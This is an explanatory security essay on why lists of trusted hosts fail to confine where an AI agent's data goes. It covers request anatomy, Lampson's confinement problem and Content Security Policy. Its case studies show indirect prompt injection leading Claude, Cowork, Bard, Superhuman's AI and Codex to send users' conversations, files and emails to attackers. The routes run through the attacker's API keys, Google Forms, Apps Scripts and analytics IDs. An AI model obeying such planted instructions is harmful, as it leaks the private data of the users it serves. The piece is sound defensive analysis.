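# Why lists of trusted hosts fail to bound where an AI agent's data goes

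## What a list of trusted hosts checks, and when that is enough

A host list is a list of approved server names. Software that enforces it allows requests to those servers and blocks all other requests. The host is the part of a web address that names the server. For example, the host in api.example.com/v1/files is api.example.com. Companies that build AI agents use host lists to limit where an agent can send the data it handles. Host lists are appealing because a machine can apply one without any judgement and an administrator can read it in a minute. But many people may have access to the same server, and its name does not determine which of them can read the data after it arrives.

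An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, open files and call outside services. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells its customers that agents generate their actions from context and goals, so the files and web pages they process can influence what they do. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them as if its user had given them. The aim is often exfiltration, which means moving data to a recipient its owner did not intend. A recipient here means any person or organisation able to read the data after it arrives.

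Developers train models to resist such instructions, with good but incomplete results. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports how Claude Opus 4.7, one of the company's earlier models, did on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. But in an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting the company's coding agent, Claude Code, with malicious instructions, and the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. The agent had little reason to suspect the instructions because they came through the user rather than a web page. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as limits on outgoing traffic, work in such a case. A host list is the most common way to limit outgoing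 traffic.

### The parts of a web request

Suppose an agent uploads a text file to a storage service. The request might look like this:

```
POST /v1/files?project=42 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Authorization: Bearer (secret key)
Content-Type: text/plain

Notes from Tuesday's meeting
```

POST is the method, or kind of action. A GET request fetches something, while a POST request submits something. The path is /v1/files, and the query string is the part after the question mark. The lines below are headers. One of them carries a credential, which is a key, token or password the server uses to identify the account making the request. The body follows the blank line.

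Under *HTTP Semantics*, the IETF standard for web requests, a URL's path and query string identify a resource within the server's own namespace, and each server controls how those names map to resources. The path /v1/files could therefore lead to a private archive on one host and a public notice board on another, and nobody can tell which from the address alone.

| Part | In the example | What it can decide | Does a host check use it? | Can a proxy read it without decrypting? |
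|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | api.example.com | Which named server answers | Yes | Yes |
| Port | 443, by default | Which program on that server answers | Only if the list entry includes a port | Yes |
| Method | POST | Whether the request fetches, submits or deletes | No | No |
| Path | /v1/files | Which folder, repository or function | No | No |
| Query string | project=42 | Search terms, identifiers, further addresses | No | No |
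| Credential | Authorization header | Whose account | No | No |
| Other headers | Content-Type | Format and further options | No | No |
| Body | The meeting notes | The content, sometimes also where to send it | No | No |

Data can leave in almost any of these parts. A request without a body still delivers its path and query string. The IETF recommends that software support addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, enough for about a thousand English words. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, so anyone who can read the logs can read any data in those addresses.

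The last column of the table follows from how encrypted web traffic passes through a proxy. The agent's code runs in a closed environment called a sandbox. All traffic leaving the sandbox must pass through a program called an egress proxy, which allows or refuses each request. To reach an encrypted site, the code first sends the proxy a short message, called CONNECT, with the host name and port it wants. If the proxy accepts, it opens a connection to that server and then copies bytes in both directions, acting as what the standard calls a "blind relay". The request itself, from method to body, is encrypted with TLS, the web's encryption protocol, and only the two ends of the connection hold the keys.

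The client also sends the host name in the opening message of the TLS session, normally in plain text. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, describes this name as perhaps the most sensitive information that the current version of TLS leaves unencrypted, and specifies a way to encrypt it. When the name is encrypted, an observer learns which provider the client has contacted, but not which of the sites behind that provider.

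Some proxies compare the approved host name with the TLS server name. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a system for testing coding agents in which the proxy refuses a connection if the two names point to different hosts. Without further checks, a proxy relies on the host name that the sandboxed program supplied. Anthropic warns users of its sandbox that code inside it may be able to exploit this to reach hosts outside the list. Docker, whose software also runs agents in sandboxes, considers the weakness inherent to proxying encrypted traffic.

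A proxy can decrypt the traffic that passes through it. The operator installs a certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept the proxy as the destination. The proxy then reads each request, applies its rules and re-encrypts the request for the real server. The training sandboxes in *Avalon-M1* (2026) work this way, with rules that match host, path and method. Most of the products below do not decrypt by default, partly because, as Anthropic notes, decryption adds the work of managing certificates.

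### Where AI products use host lists

AI products use host lists in three places: the browser that displays a chat, the software that handles links and images, and the network exit of a code sandbox.

In the browser, the list is part of a Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules that a website sends to the browser to limit where a page may load scripts, images and other resources from and where it may connect. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2021), a draft from the web's main standards body, defines a CSP as a mechanism for controlling what a page can fetch or execute. This matters for chat products because a model's answer can contain images, which browsers fetch without waiting for a click. If hidden instructions lead the model to write an image address containing private data, the browser sends out that data when it requests the image. A CSP can restrict images to listed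 hosts. Microsoft did this for its Bing Chat assistant in May 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, whose author had reported the leak.

Web developers designed CSP mainly to prevent cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a page to run hostile code. As *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) explains, an entry in a CSP list can be a host name or a wildcard such as *.example.org, which approves every subdomain of example.org. Later versions also accept paths, but according to the paper, site owners cannot rely on them to restrict where resources come from. The paper also points out that the scheme depends on approved domains serving only safe content, and its measurements of real policies showed that they often do not. Preventing exfiltration depends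 on a different assumption, that attackers cannot read what the browser sends to approved hosts. This can be false even when a server delivers only harmless pictures, because the server can keep a log that an attacker reads.

Some products check each link or image address in their own software before the agent fetches it or the application displays it. OpenAI added such a filter to ChatGPT in December 2023, though Embrace The Red found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked it. OpenAI gives two reasons why it isn't enough for a filter to allow only well-known websites. Many legitimate sites can forward a visitor to another address, so a request to an approved host can end up elsewhere. People also visit many sites beyond the most popular ones, so a strict list produces frequent warnings that users learn to click through. OpenAI's current filter checks the exact address.

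Vendors depend most heavily on host lists in the egress proxies of code sandboxes. In Claude Code's Linux sandbox, Anthropic gives commands no network connection of their own. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each connection's host name against a list that starts empty, and an entry without a port allows every port on that host. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar control for the company's coding agent. Internet access is either off or on, and when it is on, the customer can start with an empty list or a preset list of common software sources. GitHub puts its Copilot agent behind a firewall with a recommended host list, citing the risk of exfiltration. When running its own coding agent, Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

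OpenAI also lets customers restrict an agent to GET and two related HTTP methods. This restriction covers more than the host and blocks ordinary uploads, but it doesn't limit what the agent puts in the path or query string. The agent can still send out a thousand words by including them in a URL.

The browser and the link filter handle the whole address before it is encrypted, so if they check only the host, it is because the designers of the product or the standard chose that. An egress proxy that does not decrypt traffic can read little besides the host. The lists are also separate. In Claude Code, the sandbox's list governs shell commands but not the agent's web-fetching tool, which runs outside the sandbox under its own permission rules. An administrator who tightens one list may leave another path open.

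### The condition a host list has to meet

Let L be the host list and r a request. The check is then a single line:

r passes if host(r) ∈ L.

Let R(r) be the set of recipients of the request, everyone who can read its data after it arrives. This set depends on much more than the host:

R(r) = f(host, path, query, credential, what the server does next).

The last item covers everything that happens after the data reaches the server. The server may store the data, display it on a public page, forward it to another company or write it to a log. The method and the body influence what the server does at this stage.

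Finally, let T be the set of people and organisations that the data's owner trusts with it. The host list keeps the data within T exactly when the following holds:

for every request r that can be built, if host(r) ∈ L, then R(r) ⊆ T.

A list of trusted hosts can bound where data goes only if no request to an approved host, however it is composed, has a recipient outside the trusted set T. The function f has five inputs and the check reads only one of them, so the result must stay inside T whatever values the other four take.

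A host's reach is the set of all recipients that any request to it can have. In these terms, the condition is that the reach of every host on the list must lie within T. A single host whose reach extends outside T breaks the guarantee for the whole list. Adding an entry either widens the list's total reach or leaves it unchanged. A wildcard entry must satisfy the condition for every subdomain it covers, including any created later.

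The word "every" is needed because an attacker using indirect prompt injection tries to choose the agent's request, and has no reason to choose a typical one. If 999 out of 1,000 possible requests to a host stay within T, the attacker will try to make the agent send the one that doesn't. Requests "that can be built" must also include those made from parts that the attacker supplies, such as a path or a credential written into the hidden instructions. Ordinary software often doesn't need so strict a condition. A payroll program sends only the requests that its programmers wrote, perhaps a dozen kinds, so an administrator can reasonably check only whether those are safe.

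Even when a host list falls short of this standard, a leak may be unlikely, because a model usually ignores hidden instructions and few attackers will find the one dangerous request. A company can reasonably consider both factors when it decides how much risk to accept, but neither comes from the host list. The company installed the list for cases where the model's training fails, and any protection that depends on that training fails in the same cases.

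The condition assumes that the proxy has identified the host correctly. The warnings from Anthropic and Docker show that this can also go wrong, but everything that follows applies even to a proxy that never makes that mistake.

### An internal wiki, a code host and a model vendor's API

Suppose a company's agent works on confidential plans. Its host list has three entries: the company's internal wiki, a code host where anyone can open an account, and the API (the interface programs use to access a service) of the vendor whose model runs the agent. Anyone can become a customer of that vendor. Let T contain the company's employees and, to be generous, the staff of the code host and the model vendor, both of which have contracts with the company.

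The wiki runs on the company's own network, and only employees have accounts. A list can include such a host; the Claude Code proxy, for instance, connects to an approved intranet name that resolves to a private address. An attacker who controls the agent completely could have it paste the plans into the most widely read page of the wiki, but the readers would all be employees. Changing the path or the credential would only select another page read by employees or another employee's account. If the wiki has no public pages or guest accounts and does not pass content to outside services, its reach lies within T and checking the host name is enough.

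That result depends on T as well as on the wiki. If the plans concern layoffs and only the personnel department may see them, T is a few dozen people. Most wiki pages have readers outside that group, so the same entry fails.

Outsiders can read much of what an agent sends to the code host. The path in a request determines which repository it concerns, and repositories belong to students, competitors and anonymous strangers as well as to the company. Many are public. Anyone on the internet can read a comment that an agent adds to a public project, and an attacker can read whatever the agent writes to the attacker's private repository. The proxy sees the same approved hostname in both cases. Docker warns customers that allowing a broad domain such as github.com allows all content on it, including what users upload, and that agents could use this for exfiltration. Anthropic gives a similar warning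 about the same domain. The risk exists even if the code host's staff are honest, because their service is to store and publish what users submit.

An administrator may not be able to remove such an entry. For example, GitHub's firewall for Copilot always allows some hosts that the agent needs to work with GitHub.

Every customer of the model vendor's API may use the same path, with the credential determining whose account a request belongs to. Some of these APIs also store files, so a file sent with an outsider's credential goes into the outsider's account, where the outsider can read it. Anthropic now describes a host list as a grant of capabilities, since each entry allows access to every function the host offers. *Who Grades the Agent?* finds a milder form of the problem even when everyone uses one account, because an agent could leave stored objects there for a later run to pick up.

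The API entry is the hardest to remove because the agent can't reach its model without it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the server-management system Kubernetes, recommends blocking all outgoing traffic except internal name lookups, an internal gateway and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model's address. This is about as short as a useful list can get, but the one outside host still fails the condition if the vendor's API has the features described above. The design has other layers of protection, and a short list leaves an attacker fewer places to try, but it does not confine the data by itself.

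Of the three hosts, only the wiki can meet the condition, because it admits only people whom the company already trusts with the data. Reputation has little to do with this, since the code host and the model vendor may well have better security teams than the company does.

### Lampson's confinement argument

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the general form of this problem. A customer runs someone else's program on private data. The program may do its job perfectly and still pass the data to the program's owner, and the customer will generally see no sign of the leak. Confinement means running the program so that it cannot leak the data.

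Lampson's first rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program to call any other program. This is certain to work, but he rejects it as impractical because programs need at least the services of the operating system (which he calls the supervisor). A confined program can safely call another confined program, since nothing can leak through it, but the customer has to be able to trust any called program that cannot be confined. Lampson calls the resulting rule transitivity. It requires that any untrusted program called by a confined program be confined too.

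In this rule, Lampson defines a called program as "trusted" if the customer believes that it will not leak the data and will not help any confined program that calls it leak it.

The argument applies almost unchanged to agents, with the agent as the confined program. A sandbox with no network access is total isolation, which is safe but often useless. Each entry on a host list lets the agent call an outside program that the company cannot confine, because it runs on another organisation's machines. The company must therefore trust that program in both parts of the definition. People who approve a well-known code host are usually thinking of the first part, that the operator is reputable and will not steal the data. The approval fails on the second part, because a service that stores files for anyone and shows them to whomever the uploader chooses will help a confined program leak data, even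 if nobody is malicious and nothing malfunctions.

In one of Lampson's examples of a leak, a program writes the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory, and the owner collects it later. The same can happen through an account on a shared service, such as the code host or the model API. Lampson groups such leaks under storage. He separates them from legitimate channels, such as the bill that the program's owner receives, and from covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the machine. A web request can leak data in all three ways. The uploaded file is storage, the usage record on an account resembles the bill, and even the timing of empty requests could carry a few bits to someone who watches the server.

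Lampson was moderately hopeful about closing these channels in an operating system. Their number is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and whoever writes the system must find and block each one, although he doubts that any rigorous method would find them all in even a moderately complex system. The company can attempt this for its wiki because it runs the software and can turn off guest accounts, public pages and outgoing notifications. It can't do the same for a public code host or a model vendor's API, whose operators add functions for all their customers. It can still control the request before it leaves. For the model API, that means controlling which account's credential the request may carry, which a list of host names cannot specify.

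## When a credential or account number decides who receives the data

When many customers, or tenants, share a host, the credential alone can decide which of them receives the data. If an agent uploads the same meeting notes twice, once with the company's key and once with someone else's, the second copy can end up in that other person's account.

| | With the company's key | With an outsider's key |
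|---|---|---|
| Host | api.example.com | api.example.com |
| Method and path | POST /v1/files | POST /v1/files |
| Credential | The company's key | The outsider's key |
| Body | Tuesday's meeting notes | Tuesday's meeting notes |
| Result of the host check | Pass | Pass |
| Account that stores the file | The company's | The outsider's |

The server handles both requests correctly. It checks that the key is valid, looks up the account and stores the file there. If the service has a million customers, the single entry api.example.com covers a million possible recipients, and anyone who opens an account adds another.

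The attacker puts a key for their own account in the hidden instructions, and the agent sends it with the upload, so the data goes to the attacker's account. Security teams usually worry about credentials leaving a sandbox, whereas this attack brings one in. Keeping the company's keys out of the sandbox is good practice for other reasons, but it doesn't prevent this leak. The service can use the attacker's key to identify which account to investigate, but by then the data has gone.

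### The Claude Files API

In October 2025 Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind Embrace The Red, demonstrated this leak in Claude. Anthropic had recently allowed the sandbox in which Claude runs code to make network requests. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that the default setting was "Package managers only", which, according to Anthropic's documentation, let Claude install software from approved sources such as npm, PyPI and GitHub. The setting used a short list of hosts, and the first was api.anthropic.com, which hosts Anthropic's own API.

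Rehberger first wondered whether an attacker could use that entry to send a user's messages to the attacker's own Anthropic account. He then found a more effective route in the Files API, which lets customers upload files for use with Claude. The account holder can see uploaded files in Anthropic's web console and retrieve them through the API.

In his demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude fetched the user's last conversation using a new feature for searching past chats, saved the conversation as a file in the sandbox and uploaded it with the attacker's key. The file appeared in the attacker's console. Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, or several million words of plain text, and an attacker could make several.

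The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused the instructions for some time. According to Embrace The Red, Claude treated a key in plain text as particularly suspicious. Rehberger eventually got the attack to work again but did not publish the exact instructions. Claude's refusals gave the user some protection, but not reliably. The host list gave no protection, because every attempt that got past the model went to an approved host.

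Rehberger warned that users might wrongly assume the default setting was secure. Its name referred to installing software, but its entry for api.anthropic.com allowed anything a customer can do through Anthropic's API. He thought other hosts on the list might permit similar attacks, but he did not demonstrate any. He suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic closed his report as out of scope but reversed that decision five days later.

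### The same route in Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work that runs on the user's computer, as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed that the same attack worked there. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) linked to the report on 14 January and called the attack a "creative workaround", although Rehberger had published the central idea the previous October.

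PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents, uploads a file found online that contains hidden instructions, and asks for an analysis. Claude then uploads a loan estimate from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account without needing the user's approval. The attacker can then ask Claude questions about the document, which includes financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

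PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this demonstration. In a separate test, PromptArmor tricked Claude Opus 4.5, which it described as more resistant to hidden instructions, into sending customer records the same way. Neither test gives a success rate, so we can't tell from them how much safer the stronger model was.

By ordinary standards, Cowork isolated its agent well. It ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files, which could access little on the real computer beyond the folder the user had chosen. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. These measures could not stop the upload because Claude needed to read the folder, the product needed Anthropic's API, and the attacker supplied the API key. Anthropic later wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" and that the data had left anyway.

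Anthropic also wrote that its model-level defences could not have helped, because there was nothing unusual for them to detect. Rehberger's experience suggests this is overstated, since Claude had refused many of his attempts in the earlier product.

### From "destination filter" to "capability grant"

In its May 2026 account of the incident, Anthropic says it had thought of the host list as a "destination filter", a list of domains Claude could safely contact. It now thinks "capability grant" may be a better description. On this view, approving api.anthropic.com had meant approving all its functions, including file uploads to any Anthropic account.

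An administrator reviewing a new entry should therefore treat the list as a grant rather than a filter, and read the API's documentation to find out what an attacker could do with the host. If the administrator asks only whether the host is reputable, Anthropic's own API will obviously pass in an Anthropic product.

Reviewing the API's functions isn't enough either, because the risk also depends on which account a function acts on. Suppose an administrator reviews the whole API and approves file uploads because the staff need them. An upload to the attacker's account uses the same function. Uploading a file to the user's own account keeps it under the user's control, but permission to upload to any account allows the leak. Anthropic's fix therefore checks the account, using a proxy that accepts only the credential issued to that session.

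Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers could not perform it. A request from Cowork looks the same at the API as one from any other client. Uploading a file with a valid key is normal traffic, and the servers cannot detect that the file came from somebody else's computer.

Other agents also need to reach their models, so similar entries appear on other lists. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a tightly restricted environment for testing coding agents, where all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy with a fixed list of 205 allowed domains. The researchers adapted this list from the default for Claude Code on the web. The proxy also allows the vendor's host for whichever agent is running, such as api.anthropic.com for Claude Code or chatgpt.com for OpenAI's Codex. Since the fixed list already includes api.anthropic.com, agents from other vendors can reach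 it too. This may matter little in a test without private data, but a company that copied the list for real work would also be allowing traffic to that host.

### Google Analytics and the account number in the address

Website owners encountered the same problem years before AI agents existed. Google Analytics collects statistics about a site's visitors. The site's owner opens an account, receives a tracking ID and adds it to the site's pages with a piece of Google's code. Each visitor's browser then sends records to www.google-analytics.com, with the tracking ID in the query string, and Google stores them in the account with that ID.

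A tracking ID identifies the account that receives data from a page. Anyone can find the ID in the page's source code and use it to send data to the account, but it isn't a credential, because it doesn't let them read the account's reports. An attacker can still use a tracking ID to move data out of a page, as they could with an API key, because whoever writes the request chooses the account that receives the data.

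GitHub (2017) described this problem early on. The company had asked the security firm Cure53 what an attacker who could insert content into GitHub's pages could still do under the site's Content Security Policy. The policy let pages load images only from a short list of hosts, which included Google Analytics. Cure53 found that an attacker could insert an image whose address named the attacker's own Analytics account and captured part of the surrounding page. The captured text could include the secret tokens that protect forms against forged submissions.

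In response, GitHub changed how its own pages reported to Google Analytics and removed the host from its list for images. It kept the host on the separate list for connections that scripts make, because its analytics still needed the host on one of the two lists. An attacker who could insert only an image could no longer use this route. Any script running on the page could still send data to Google Analytics, so GitHub now depended on the rest of its policy to keep hostile scripts out.

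Linus Särud, a researcher working with the security company Detectify, returned to the finding in January 2018. He pointed out that Google did not check which website a record came from, so a tracking address made for one company's site also worked on another's. He advised site owners to ask, for every service in their policy, whether an attacker could read information submitted to it. That question is close to the condition a host list has to meet, because it concerns who receives the data rather than the service's reputation.

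### Why CSP ignores the account number

A browser can read the query string when it applies a policy, but it still cannot tell two Analytics accounts apart, because the rules of CSP tell it to ignore that part of the address. Suppose a policy contains this entry for an imaginary analytics service:

```
analytics.example.com/collect
```

Both of these addresses match it:

```
https://analytics.example.com/collect?account=1111
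https://analytics.example.com/collect?account=2222
```

In the Content Security Policy Level 2 standard of December 2016, W3C states that "Query strings have no impact on matching". Under the Level 3 draft of May 2026, the browser still compares only the scheme (such as https), host, port and path. Adding a path to an allowlist entry therefore doesn't help when every customer's records go to the same path.

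CSP's developers considered matching query strings and rejected the idea. In October 2012, while they were working out how a policy should handle paths, Mike West of Google asked on W3C's mailing list whether an entry ending in ?id=2 should match a request that contained id=2 along with another parameter, and whether the order of the parameters should matter. Adam Barth (2012) answered that CSP should not support query strings, because path matching was most useful for restricting a page to a directory known to be safe.

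Barth's reason makes sense for loading scripts, since site owners can keep safe files in their own directory. It doesn't cover requests that send data out, where the query string may determine who receives it. West's questions show that a rule for query strings would have taken some care to write, but a policy that could require a specific value for one parameter would have been enough to identify an account.

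Site owners cannot write such a requirement, even as a note to the browser. Brian Smith (2014) pointed out that an example list entry in a draft of Level 2 included a query string, which the syntax didn't permit. W3C removed the query string before publishing the final standard.

The Level 2 standard nevertheless notes that scripts can use their connections for exfiltration. W3C offers the connect-src directive to limit those connections to "origins you trust". An origin is a combination of scheme, host and port, so all Google Analytics customers receive their data at the same origin. A site owner can trust Google with visitor statistics but have good reason not to trust other account holders there.

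### Card skimmers on an approved host

By 2020 criminals were using Google Analytics to steal payment details. In an attack called web skimming, they insert code into an online shop to copy what customers type, including card numbers. They often sent the data to hosts they had registered under misspelled versions of well-known names, such as Google Analytics. A list of trusted hosts blocks these because the misspelled names aren't on it, but it can't stop criminals from sending the data through the real service.

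Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found about two dozen shops in Europe and the Americas where that had happened, according to Securelist's *Web skimming with Google Analytics*. The inserted code collected everything that visitors entered, along with details such as their IP addresses, and sent it to Google Analytics under the attackers' tracking IDs. The attackers read it in their own accounts. The Hacker News (2020) reported that Sansec, a Dutch company that tracks skimming, had followed a similar campaign against several shops since 17 March that year.

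Kaspersky did not report how many of the infected shops had a CSP, so its findings do not show how often the attackers got data past one. The attackers may have had another motive for using Google Analytics, which was to avoid suspicion. Kaspersky's *Attackers have found a new way to steal online shoppers’ payment details* (2020) points out that an administrator inspecting the code would see what looked like an ordinary connection to the service. GitHub and Särud had already explained the principle, but Kaspersky had not seen it used in a crime before, and its analyst called the technique new.

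Google told Kaspersky that it had ongoing investments in spam detection. Spam in an analytics account usually means records that the owner doesn't want. In this case the owner wanted the records, and the people harmed were customers of a shop with no connection to the account.

In the same month, June 2020, the web security company PerimeterX, now HUMAN Security, used a March 2020 scan of the 3 million most popular domains to count how many sites had approved the service (*Exfiltrating User’s Private Data Using Google Analytics to Bypass CSP*, 2020). About 210,000 of the domains, or 7%, had a CSP. Of those, 17,000 allowed Google Analytics, more than allowed any other host.

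The 17,000 sites are about 8% of those with a policy, but the policies on the other 92% did not necessarily keep data in. PerimeterX found that most policies did little beyond requiring encrypted connections or controlling how pages could be embedded in one another. Where a policy sets no limit on destinations, a skimmer can send data to any host without using Google Analytics. The count of 17,000 may also be too high, because PerimeterX did not separate policies that let a page send data to Google from policies that only let it load Google's script, and some of the second kind might have blocked the transfer.

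HUMAN Security demonstrated this route on Twitter's login page, whose policy listed www.google-analytics.com. The researchers ran their own script on the page, and it sent the username and password to an Analytics account they controlled. They did not show that an outsider could get such a script onto the page. The test assumed that hostile code was already running, which is when the host list is supposed to limit the damage.

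### Whether this is the service's authentication problem

PerimeterX called its result a CSP bypass. Michael Rogers of Tala Security, which also sold website protection, disagreed in *When is a “CSP bypass” not a CSP bypass?* on Security Boulevard. He argued that CSP blocks whatever the site has not approved, and these sites had approved Google Analytics to receive data. If an attacker could substitute a different account, that was a "Google authentication issue".

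He was right that the browser had followed the policy. *Data Exfiltration in the Face of CSP* (Van Acker, Hausknecht and Sabelfeld, 2016) recounts that the Mozilla researchers who proposed CSP promised that visitors' information would go only to the site itself or to other hosts the site had authorised. A skimmer that sends card numbers to Google Analytics doesn't break that promise, because Google Analytics is an authorised host, but the promise doesn't cover who can read the data there.

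Experts also disagreed about whether CSP should prevent exfiltration. Van Acker and colleagues quote participants in W3C's discussions who said that this had never been a goal and that trying to close every route wasn't worthwhile. One of the standard's editors wanted to keep at least some protection. Other researchers had built systems that relied on CSP to confine untrusted code. An earlier paper by Chen and colleagues had described an attacker sending data through an approved site and collecting it later. For anyone who relied on CSP for confinement, the leak was equally serious whether or not it counted as a bypass.

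Rogers's argument is weaker in its second half, which blames authentication. Authentication establishes who is making a request or whose account it concerns. Comparing Google Analytics with Anthropic's Files API shows how much authentication would help.

| | Google Analytics | Anthropic's Files API |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies the account | A public tracking ID | A secret API key |
| Where it is in the request | Query string | Header |
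| Who can send data to the account | Anyone who knows the ID | Anyone who holds the key |
| Why the host check missed it | CSP ignores query strings | The proxy checked only the destination |
| Who could read the leaked data | The attacker | The attacker |

Anthropic's API required a valid secret key for every upload, a form of authentication that Google Analytics lacked. The attacker provided the key to their own account, so the API correctly identified that account and delivered the file to it. If Google had required a secret for each record, skimmers could have included the secrets for their own accounts in the code they inserted.

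Rogers's objection is stronger if Google's fault was accepting data from a site that had not agreed to use the account. Google could ask each site to declare which accounts may receive its visitors' data, and reject data sent to any other account. This authorisation check would have stopped the skimmers as long as Google could reliably tell where each record came from. A drawback is that, as Särud notes, companies also put tracking images in emails to learn whether someone has opened them, and an email has no website for Google to check. Anthropic's servers had even less information, since nothing in an upload distinguished Cowork from any other client.

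Security Boulevard also reports that Rogers conceded the problem applies to every approved resource and is much bigger than Google, which makes it hard to treat as one company's mistake. A service that accepts data for many customers will normally deliver it to whichever customer the request identifies, and anyone who approves the service's host has to expect that. PerimeterX was right that the site owner had no way to tell the browser that only one account was acceptable. Each company recommended monitoring of the kind it sold, so both had a commercial interest in the argument, but their descriptions of what happened agree.

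HUMAN Security proposed that services move the account number into the path or a subdomain, where CSP can check it. A shop could then approve a host such as shop-1111.analytics.example.com, and the browser would block data meant for any other account. The service would have to redesign its addresses, and the shop would have to list the full hostname. According to Securelist, administrators were approving Google Analytics with the wildcard *.google-analytics.com. If each account had its own subdomain, that wildcard would approve all of them.

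## When a path or subdomain decides who receives the data

Many services already put the customer's name in the address, as HUMAN Security proposed, so a browser or link filter can read it there. Suppose a company called Acme keeps a file on an imaginary storage service. The service could tell its customers apart by path or by subdomain:

| | By path | By subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| Acme's file | storage.example.com/acme/notes.txt | acme.storage.example.com/notes.txt |
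| A stranger's file | storage.example.com/stranger/notes.txt | stranger.storage.example.com/notes.txt |
| Host entry that approves only Acme | Impossible | acme.storage.example.com |
| Host entry that approves everyone | storage.example.com | *.storage.example.com |

When customers share one host and differ only by path, a host list has to approve all of them or none. Subdomains give each customer a separate host name, so an exact entry can approve just one. But if administrators approve the parent domain with a wildcard, they approve every customer's subdomain.

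### Forms and scripts under one host

An online form is a simple case of separation by path. Someone creates a form, and the service gives it an identifier that appears in the address. On an imaginary service, a response might arrive like this:

```
https://forms.example.com/f/7Q2K/submit?answer=Tuesday
```

When someone submits the answer "Tuesday" to forms.example.com with 7Q2K in the path, the server adds it to the responses that the owner of form 7Q2K can read. The person answering needs no account and sends no credential. If the path contains 9XW4 instead, the answer goes to a different owner, but the host is still forms.example.com.

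If a form service accepts answers in the query string, anything that makes a browser fetch the URL, such as an image in a chatbot's message, also submits the form. The browser can't detect that the URL doesn't lead to an image until the server replies, and by then the form's owner has the data.

Johann Rehberger used a similar route in 2023 against Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. Bard had just gained access to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs, so it could read documents that attackers shared with them. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how hidden instructions in such a document led Bard to write an image address containing text from the user's conversation. Bard's Content Security Policy blocked images from Rehberger's own server but allowed them from *.google.com and *.googleusercontent.com.

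Google also lets customers write small programs called Apps Scripts, which it runs on script.google.com when someone visits their URLs. Rehberger wrote one that copied the query string of every request into a Google document he owned, and set it to accept requests without a sign-in. Second Thoughts' *Anatomy of a Hack* explains that an identifier in the URL's path tells Google which script to run. The wildcard approved the host for every script, including Rehberger's, and an exact entry for script.google.com would have done the same.

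Google wrote this policy for its own product and approved only its own domains. Google's servers received the request, ran the script and stored the document, but Rehberger could read the data. He reported the problem on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a fix a month later. The policy had not changed and Bard still displayed images, so he suspected Google had started filtering the addresses Bard wrote.

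Google made a similar exception in Colab, its service for running code in a browser. Colab showed a confirmation page before opening a link from an AI answer, but in 2024 Embrace The Red found that links to Google's own domains, including links to Apps Scripts, skipped the page. Unlike the attack on Bard, this one needed the user to click the link.

Other companies have the same problem when they approve a Google host. The email application Superhuman had listed docs.google.com in its CSP. That host serves Google Forms as well as documents, and a form's creator can make links that submit pre-filled answers. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a user who asks the application's AI to summarise recent mail. One message, which the user need not have opened, contains hidden instructions. The AI follows them and writes an image address that is a link to the attacker's form,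 filled in with text from the other emails. When the user's browser requests the image, it submits the form, and the attacker can read the text in the form's responses.

In PromptArmor's test, a single answer sent out the full text of several emails, including financial, legal and medical information, and another sent parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor reported this on Friday 5 December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the affected features the following Monday. Removing docs.google.com from the policy would not have been enough, because the AI could also fetch web pages from any address to answer questions.

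After OpenAI extended Codex from coding to everyday tasks, a malicious email led it to send the contents of other emails to the same kind of form, a Google Form, according to PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*. PromptArmor told OpenAI about the problem on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed it. PromptArmor does not describe how Codex checked image addresses, so this case is weaker evidence about host lists than the Superhuman one.

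PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) says that organisations add docs.google.com to their allowlists because their staff keep documents there. They add npm's registry, a public library of JavaScript software, because agents need to install packages. But anyone with a free npm account can also publish packages, so hidden instructions could lead an agent to publish private data in a package the attacker can read. Publishing requires a package name and a credential, and the attacker can supply both.

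### Wildcards and customers who have not signed up yet

A developer whose agent needs one virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud might approve *.azure.com. But any Azure customer can rent a virtual machine and give it a name under cloudapp.azure.com, so an attacker can control a host that matches the developer's entry. PromptArmor gives this example and recommends approving the exact name of the machine the agent needs instead. It gives the same advice for *.amazonaws.com, since Amazon's customers receive storage addresses under that domain.

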